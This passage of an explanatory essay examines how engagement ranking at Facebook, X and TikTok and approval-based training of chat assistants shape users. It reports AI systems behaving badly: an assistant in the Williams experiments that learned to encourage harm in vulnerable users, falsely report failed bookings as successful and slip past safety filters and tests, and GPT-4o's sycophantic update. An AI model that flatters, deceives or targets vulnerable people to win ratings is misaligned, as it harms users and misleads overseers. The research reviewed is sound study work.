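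Facebook's spokesman replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. This is probably true, but the claim in the memos was narrower, that the change had made Facebook angrier. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to addressing that claim when he said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to track these problems down.

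### Whether feeds became more political

In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, researchers outside the company looked for effects of the 2018 change (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026). They asked 1,115 Americans for lists of the public pages and groups they followed, then collected 193 million posts, dating from 2012 to 2023, from a sample of those pages and groups. They used a language model to label each post as political or not. They then fitted a statistical model to the data from before the change and used it to predict what would have happened without it.

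The share of political posts was 15.5% higher than predicted in the first year and 22.1% higher by the fourth. These are relative increases. If 18 of every 100 posts would otherwise have been political, roughly the average for the whole period, a 15.5% increase would raise that to about 21. The number of political posts hardly changed, so the share must have risen because posts about other topics fell, by about a sixth in this example.

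Zaman and colleagues conclude that Facebook's ranking filtered out non-political posts. Their data can't show this, because they counted all the posts that pages published, whether or not Facebook put them in anyone's feed. If non-political posts became scarcer in these data, pages must have published fewer of them, perhaps because those posts had lost their audience.

The timing is also weak evidence of the cause. Using the same method, the researchers found that political posts rose by 4.2% in the year after a ranking change in June 2016, but that year included a presidential election. They found almost no effect from Facebook's attempt to show people less politics in 2021, which is to be expected if the method still counts posts that Facebook has pushed down the feed. The study also did not measure anger, so it cannot confirm or refute what Facebook's staff reported. Its main result is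 better evidence of what pages posted than of what users saw.

### How ranking changes what people post

Some political parties told Facebook's staff how their posts had changed. In April 2019, two company researchers wrote that a Polish party's social media team estimated the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%, and explicitly attributed the rise to the new algorithm. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and they had a reason to blame the algorithm for their negative campaigning.

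If such accounts are right, ranking can influence even people who never see a ranked feed, because creators learn which posts spread and change what they post for everyone. Suppose that 2 in 10 of the posts available to a user are angry, and ranking raises this to 4 in 10 in her feed. Creators notice, and a year later 5 in 10 available posts are angry, as are 7 in 10 in her feed. An experiment comparing her feed with a chronological one would show a gap of 2 posts in 10 both times, but it would not detect the 3 extra angry posts in 10 that both feeds now contain.

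*Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary by Clementson (2026) published on 19 November, discusses two experiments with mixed results. The Facebook and Instagram experiment detected no significant change in political attitudes, while the X experiment found a shift in some opinions. Clementson argues that such results are compatible with serious damage to the information available to everyone, because engagement ranking gradually selects which kinds of message people produce. Neither experiment tested this claim, since both measured effects on users and did not track how people's posts changed in response to ranking. Munger had argued earlier, from his own model of supply and demand, that feedback from audiences to producers is by far the largest effect of social media.

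*From likes to trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) describes experiments in which users could reward a post with a "Trust". People who received Trusts shared more posts that were accurate and fewer that were interesting but false. Changing the rewards can therefore change what people share, although these rewards came from other users and not from a ranking algorithm.

The evidence on politicians is mixed. Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026), in *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates’ Issue Agendas on Twitter?*, studied more than 3.4 million tweets by candidates in the 2020 and 2022 American elections. Tweets about divisive subjects such as guns and abortion got much more engagement than tweets about the economy or health care. But candidates mostly discussed the subjects that voters cared about, and those who gained most from divisive subjects were no more likely to raise them. Ramaswamy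 and Bailey think this is partly because the extra engagement shrinks as a candidate returns to the same subject. Their study covered candidates' choice of subjects but not their tone, so a candidate could still have learned to discuss health care more nastily.

Michael Kistner and colleagues also studied tone, analysing 4.7 million Twitter posts, 2.4 million Facebook posts and 184,000 email newsletters by members of Congress, according to Petrova's *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds*. Attacks on opponents earned disproportionate engagement, and politicians' language became steadily more partisan on both platforms between 2011 and 2022. But it also became more partisan in the newsletters, which go straight to subscribers without any engagement ranking. Politicians may have carried habits from social media into their newsletters, or something else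 may have made them more partisan everywhere.

### What X's code reveals

Published code can settle some questions about intention without a leak. If X's engineers had written a rule that promoted one party's posts, anyone reading a complete copy of the code could find it.

*X just open sourced its algorithm* describes the code Twitter released in March 2023 as many separate programs with hundreds of features that engineers had chosen by hand. In January 2026, Elon Musk promised to publish the new code within a week and update it every four weeks with notes on the changes (post reproduced in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*). X published a larger update on 15 May, with a version of the ranking process that outsiders could run. The code now centres on one large model adapted from the language model Grok. X's engineers said they had removed every hand-engineered feature and most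 hand-written rules.

Engineers still make some decisions by hand. They set the weights on predicted responses, which X published in August, and they kept rules such as the one that stops a prolific author from filling the feed. A predicted reply now counts ten times as much as a predicted like, compared with up to 27 times in the 2023 code.

X has not published the weights of the model it runs or the user logs it trained the model on. The weights are numbers that training sets, rather than engineers, and any strategy the model learned would be in them. The 2026 code is easier to read than the 2023 code, but a post's rank now depends more on what X keeps private. Outsiders also have to trust that X runs the code it published.

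### American lawsuits over addictive design

Families, school districts and governments in the United States have filed thousands of lawsuits alleging that social media companies knowingly sought to addict children. Morris, in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, cites a Bloomberg count of about 9,800 pending personal injury cases. In recent cases, the plaintiffs blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. People designed those features, so the dispute is much more about what the companies knew and wanted than about what their software learned by itself.

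Juries have decided very few of these cases. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million (Novak Jones, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so a plaintiff can prove it without proving that a company wanted to addict anyone. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies have appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Also in March, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta.

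Most of the other prominent cases have ended in settlements, which leave the allegations undecided. In August, Meta agreed to pay nearly every state and territory up to $18 billion in total and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. About $5 billion of that depends on the states reaching similar agreements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. Florida rejected the deal as too small. In early November, during jury selection, Snap settled with two teenagers who had already settled with the other companies. The next test trials should begin in March 2027.

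The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people. Meta says it stands by its record and has spent more than a decade building protections for teenagers, according to Legal Reader's *Meta Settles Social Media Addiction Suit Ahead of Bellwether Trial*. Snap says that its app opens to a camera, not a feed, and that the two teenagers' lawsuits misrepresented their experiences.

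### European proceedings under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said the law makes platforms responsible for their effects on users (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). As with the AI Act's ban on distorting behaviour, the Commission can bring a case without proving that the company intended the effect.

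On 6 February 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations broke the law, and that TikTok had not adequately assessed how they could harm users (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July, the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram, and it wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll (Stanciuc, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, 2026).

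In November the Commission turned to TikTok's recommendations themselves. According to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, its preliminary view is that the feed gives people more of whatever they engage with, including videos about depression or body image, and that TikTok's safeguards don't work. This is much closer to an allegation of emergent influence, because such a feedback loop could arise without anyone at TikTok wanting to show sad videos to unhappy teenagers.

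The Commission also said that TikTok kept recommending videos similar to ones people had marked as uninteresting. It suggested that TikTok test its algorithm regularly and stop using watch time to choose videos, according to Antena 3's *UE cere TikTok să schimbe algoritmul care recomandă videoclipuri*. TikTok replied that the Commission had misrepresented how its platform works, and that users have direct control over what they see.

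These findings are all preliminary. TikTok can examine the Commission's file and respond in writing, as Slaughter and May explain in *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches*. If the Commission makes a final decision against TikTok, it could fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### When a known effect becomes a chosen one

An effect that nobody intended at launch stops being simply unintended once the people in charge learn about it. Hagey and Horwitz reported enough dates to trace this change at Facebook.

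| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Summer 2018 | Surveys find that many users think their feeds have got worse |
| April 2019 | Company researchers report that parties have turned more negative, and a data scientist proposes limiting posts that reach people through chains of reshares |
| Spring 2020 | Facebook reduces a boost for such posts on civic and health topics |
| April 2020 | A memo records that Zuckerberg won't extend this widely if it costs much engagement |
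| August 2021 | Facebook announces wider tests that give predicted comments and shares less weight for political posts |

The boost raised a post in someone's feed if the system predicted that people further down the chain would comment on or share it. In early tests, reducing the boost had helped limit false content. Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change, but the memo's author reported his condition for launching it: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

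In January 2018, Facebook's managers could plausibly say they hadn't foreseen what the change would do, despite the earlier warning about reactions. James Barnes, a former employee, said the platform had become too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire. By April 2020, the managers knew about the effect, had a partial remedy and were weighing the remedy against engagement. From then on, Facebook was choosing to keep the effect wherever it did not apply the remedy.

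That doesn't make anger the company's goal, since Facebook would presumably have gladly kept the boost if it had brought more comments without more anger. But some of the comments may have depended on the anger. Many of the 16,000 comments on the BuzzFeed list came from people who were arguing, and a calmer post might not have drawn them. To that extent, the anger was a means to the engagement Facebook wanted, which makes it harder to call a side effect.

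It also matters who knew, and how well. One employee's suspicion in 2017 is weaker knowledge than a test result, and a warning that never leaves an analyst's team is little evidence of what the chief executive knew. A company also needs some time to find a remedy, since a hasty change could do more damage. If X's former head of product is right, staff knew about the effect of angry replies before the company changed its ranking. But without knowing when they found out, nobody outside X can tell whether they tolerated it for a month or for years.

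### Which documents become public

Facebook dominates this record partly because it studied itself and the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked the results. Narayanan relied partly on those documents in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute because social media companies publish so little about their algorithms. Gizmodo described the leaked documents on ranking as unfiltered but fragmented. Many of the warnings came from staff whose job was to find problems, and journalists then chose the most newsworthy ones to report. As a result, memos about features that worked as planned were less likely to reach the public.

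Lawsuits also produce a selective set of documents, because each side's lawyers present what helps their case and a settlement can keep the rest out of court. Snap's chief executive was due to testify in November, but the company settled first. A company that never investigated whether its ranking made people angry also has fewer damaging memos to find, so a shortage of them from Facebook's rivals is weak evidence that their feeds did less harm.

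## Experiments and incidents with chat assistants

Suppose the viewer closes her video app and asks a chat assistant whether she was right to shout at her sister. The assistant writes its own reply, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below it. If the company uses her click in training, the assistant learns from how much people like its answers.

### Training on approval

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it to give useful replies. As Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who's in Charge?*, a common method is to collect people's judgments of different replies and train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those judgments. Developers then reward the assistant for replies that the preference model scores highly. They now also use examples generated from written principles, but human feedback is still central.

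Much of this feedback has come from paid raters. Users' ratings are free, and a company can keep collecting them for as long as people use the product. Users' messages can also reveal their age, worries and opinions, whereas the assistant usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply. Training on users' ratings can therefore teach the assistant which replies please which kinds of people.

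Like a click, a rating is a stand-in for what people want. The viewer rates the reply before she has spoken to her sister, so her rating can't reflect whether the advice worked. If people tend to approve of replies that take their side, training on approval can produce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

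Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this could go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. The conversations were of four kinds:

- **Therapy:** the user wants to do something harmful, such as drink or steal, and approves of replies that support it.
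- **Booking:** the assistant tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the failure.
- **Advice:** the user is unsure whether to try something harmful. Users who try it enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
- **Politics:** the user asks about a divisive subject in a way that reveals an opinion.

In each round of training, the assistant held many conversations and the simulated users scored them. The researchers then made the assistant more likely to give the replies from the best-rated conversations and less likely to give those from the worst-rated ones. The next round used the updated assistant.

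Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy conversations, the assistant encouraged drug use and violence. In the booking conversations, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. It also learned to leave out the risks when an undecided user asked for advice, and to agree with extreme political views.

Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to drink, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only a small share of exploitable users. Even when that share was 2%, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still giving the others appropriate advice.

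A hypothetical example shows why training would favour this. Suppose 98 out of 100 users are each 80% likely to approve of sound advice and 20% likely to approve of encouragement. The other two are each 20% likely to approve of sound advice and 90% likely to approve of encouragement.

| What the assistant does | Approvals from the 98 | Approvals from the 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 78.4 | 0.4 | 78.8 |
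| Encourages everyone | 19.6 | 1.8 | 21.4 |
| Encourages only the two | 78.4 | 1.8 | 80.2 |

Treating the two groups differently earns the most approval, although the gain is small. To tell the groups apart, the assistant in the experiment could use a short description of each user, similar to what a chat service might store between conversations. The exploitable users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The assistant still learned to target these users when their descriptions did not call them gullible.

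The assistant encouraged harm where that raised its ratings and gave sound advice otherwise. This is good evidence of a learned strategy, and because the behaviour depended on its effect on ratings, it comes close to functional intent.

Williams and colleagues call the strategy "feedback gaming", because the assistant mostly took advantage of what users already approved of and did not necessarily change anyone. The advice conversations come closer to user tampering, because the assistant raised its later ratings by getting people to do something they had been unsure about. But the researchers admit that this part of the set-up is unrealistic.

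The strategy did not require long-term planning either, since the conversations lasted one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues added standard safety examples to the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when the examples made up to three-quarters of the data. It did improve the assistant's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

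The tests were poor at detecting the problem. Many of the harmful models scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the scores did not differ at all, presumably because the test questions did not resemble those users' messages.

The researchers also used a separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well everywhere. In the booking conversations, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to steer people away from booking instead. A user would eventually discover that she had no ticket, but she might never connect a remark about bad weather in New York to a software error.

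To see how the assistant justified its behaviour, the researchers had one of the trained models write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always included the claim that encouraging the harmful act was good for the user, and quite often included a willingness to deceive people for their own benefit. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its reply, so these statements don't establish intent, though they look like it. Williams and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from them.

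As in the experiments with recommenders, the main weakness is that the users were simulated, so the results can't show how many real people would reward the same things. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), over three times as many as the Llama model. Williams and colleagues also cite a study with real people, in which Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can teach a model to convince raters that wrong answers are right.

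### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In a milder incident a few months later, OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, on 2 May, the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The updated model flattered people and, according to the second account, also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI said it had not intended this, and its published model guidelines already discouraged sycophancy.

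OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

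Changing the balance between signals can change which reply scores highest, just as changing the weights can change a feed's ranking. The table uses made-up scores for two replies to the viewer's question about her sister.

| Reply | Main signal | User ratings | Score if ratings count for 10% | Score if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You owe her an apology" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
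| "You did nothing wrong" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Raising the weight on ratings changes the higher-scoring reply from the honest one to the flattering one, although nobody has decided that the assistant should flatter people.

Before launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, but none of those the company used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some staff who tried it by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Managers launched the update despite these concerns because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

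The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release.

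These accounts are unusually open, but they come from the company that made the mistake. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements of how much each change contributed.

### Whether the flattery was a side effect or a learned strategy

The sycophancy was probably emergent influence. OpenAI wanted people to like the model, and said in its first account that the update was meant to make the default personality feel more intuitive. But it withdrew the update within days, which it would have had little reason to do if it had wanted flattery.

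It is harder to say which kind of emergent influence the incident involved. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the incident uses a definition of sycophancy in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. On that definition, every case would be a learned strategy. But an assistant could also agree with people for reasons unrelated to approval. It might have learned the habit from the text it was first trained to predict, though Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how much sycophancy comes from that stage. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of training on human feedback, suggests that sycophancy may be helpfulness taken to an extreme, because treating the user as right makes a reply seem more helpful.

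OpenAI's explanation is consistent with the flattery being either a side effect or a learned strategy. If the main signal had been restraining an existing tendency to flatter, weakening that signal could have increased flattery as a side effect, even if nothing rewarded it. If the new ratings rewarded agreeable replies, the flattery was a learned strategy. OpenAI thought the ratings had "likely" amplified the shift.

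The company could test this by retraining the same update without the thumbs-up signal and keeping the main signal just as weak. If the flattery stayed the same, the ratings would not be the cause. Neither account reports such a test.

A learned strategy seems the better explanation for at least part of the change. The update added a reward that tends to favour agreement, and the model then agreed more. The A/B test added another round of selection, since managers kept the new version partly because users approved of it. But the strategy was simple, and nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that the model picked out vulnerable people or tried to change users so that they would approve of it more later.

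### What sycophantic advice does to people

Flattery might be harmless if people discounted it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how common flattery is and whether it affects people's judgment.

Researchers gave 11 models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of harmful acts. On average, the models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. In one case described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the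 person's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

A Reddit vote is an imperfect moral standard, and the forum's users may be harsher than most people. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, are also old by now. The team finished testing them in August 2025.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a Reddit dispute and read either a reply that took their side or one that didn't. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. Afterwards, all participants rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends. The table shows how much sycophancy changed these ratings, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

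| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply presented as coming from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views about them. A single conversation still made people about 10% less willing to make amends. Neither a friendlier tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI significantly changed these judgments.

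The live experiment compared a flattering model with a critical one, so it can't show how much of the difference between the groups came from flattery. According to the earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the researchers instructed one model to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. If the flattering model raised people's belief in being right by half a point and the critical model lowered it by half a point, the difference would be one point, about what the researchers found. A third group that talked to a balanced assistant, or to nobody, would have separated the two effects. However, the flattering model endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

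The experiments also measured intentions, so it is unknown how many people went on to apologise. Nobody could check who had been right in the participants' own conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

Participants did not seem to recognise the flattery. Those who had talked to the sycophantic model described it in their own words as objective or fair about as often as those who had talked to the other model. In the live experiment, the sycophantic model's users also rated its answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. If a company trained its assistant on these ratings, it would reward replies that made people less willing to apologise.

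### Writing assistants with an opinion

Sycophancy pushes people further towards what they already think. A writing assistant can also push them towards a different opinion by suggesting some arguments more often than others.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from an assistant set up to argue for one side. A separate group of 500 people then judged the opinions in the posts. The assistant affected both what people wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterwards. Williams-Ceci and colleagues also found that opinionated writing assistants shift users' views.

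The change in the survey answers matters more than the change in the posts. Someone in a hurry may accept a suggested sentence without agreeing with it, but haste wouldn't explain why they gave a different answer later, without the assistant's help. They may have come to believe what they had written, or they may have wanted to appear consistent.

The researchers chose the assistant's opinion, so its influence was intentional. In an ordinary product, a model could pick up a similar slant from its training text without the developer choosing it, and any influence on users would be a side effect.

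In some experiments, such as the one Hackenburg and colleagues published in June 2026, researchers instruct a model to persuade people. These experiments measure how persuasive the model can be, not how often assistants influence people without being told to. AI systems can also affect people who are not their users. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had pressured a real software maintainer during a test.

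### What 1.5 million conversations contained

To find out how often harmful influence might occur in ordinary use, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, an assistant made by the company Anthropic, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for signs of what they call disempowerment potential, which takes three forms:

- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs.
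- **Value judgment distortion:** the user hands moral judgments over to the assistant.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values.

One Claude model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable Claude model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers then worked largely from summaries of groups of similar conversations, so most of the monitoring was again automated.

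Reality distortion was the most common form of severe potential, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two severe forms were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

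Reality distortion most often took the form of sycophantic agreement. In one group of conversations, users described ordinary events, such as technical glitches, as proof that people were spying on them, and Claude told them they were right. In other conversations, people asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and came back after each answer for the next one. Users usually sought this kind of help themselves and showed little sign of resistance.

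A conversation with the potential for harm may not cause any. For example, a person can ask for help with a difficult message without the message betraying their values. The researchers therefore also looked for evidence that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted on the assistant's advice in ways that seemed to go against their own values, for instance by sending a message it had written and then regretting it. These figures probably miss some cases, because people who regret following advice may never tell the assistant.

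### How far a model can judge transcripts

A model rated the 1.5 million conversations because no person could read them all, but this method has its own problems. Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ones and found that over 95% were within one level of each other. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a conversation that a person rated moderate and the model rated severe would pass.

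Small errors also matter more when the thing being counted is rare. If the model wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce 50 false alarms per 100,000 conversations. The reported rate of severe reality distortion potential is 76 per 100,000, so most of the reported cases could then be mistakes. The filter could also cause an undercount, because in a validation test it kept only about 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

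The researchers found one clear error of this kind. They had asked the model to find users who treated Claude as an authority, but it also flagged users who made Claude call *them* "Master". The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

A transcript also can't show what the person would have believed without the assistant. Someone who thinks the neighbours are spying on him may have thought so for years. The study covers one company's product, and two of its four authors worked for that company. The rates it found may not apply to other assistants, which behave differently and attract different users.

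Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe signs rose over the year, particularly from about June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it can't be attributed to them. It was gradual, users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, and people who rate conversations are not typical users.

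### Whether ratings reward harmful replies

The same rated conversations can be used to check what Williams and colleagues had simulated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. But they gave much lower ratings when they had acted on advice or a moral judgment in a way that betrayed their own values. In these cases, they often expressed regret.

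Ratings can therefore discourage harm that people notice while rewarding harm they don't. Someone who loses a friend after sending a message knows that something went wrong, but someone whom the assistant has convinced of a conspiracy may be grateful for its help.

The comparison doesn't prove that people liked these conversations because of the harmful replies. They rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same question.

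Companies may also train on something other than raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies, such as confirming a doubtful claim or making a moral decision for the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much newer model than the one Williams and colleagues used, wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers then selected the reply that the preference model scored highest from increasingly large sets of these replies. If the preference model favoured disempowering replies, the selected replies should have been disempowering more often as the sets grew.

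The rate of disempowering replies changed little. On these conversations, the preference model gave the assistant little incentive either to disempower people or to avoid doing so. The conversations were artificial, and the model that graded the replies sometimes gave different grades to replies with no apparent difference. Still, the result fits OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update, which was that other changes had weakened a main reward signal that had kept sycophancy down.

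Rewarding longer conversations would be riskier. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, cites a finding by Moore and colleagues that conversations tended to continue when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. The endorsements did not necessarily keep people talking, since those with strong delusions may have more to say. But a company that trained its assistant to prolong conversations could end up rewarding such endorsements either way, because training would favour any replies that tended to be followed by more conversation.
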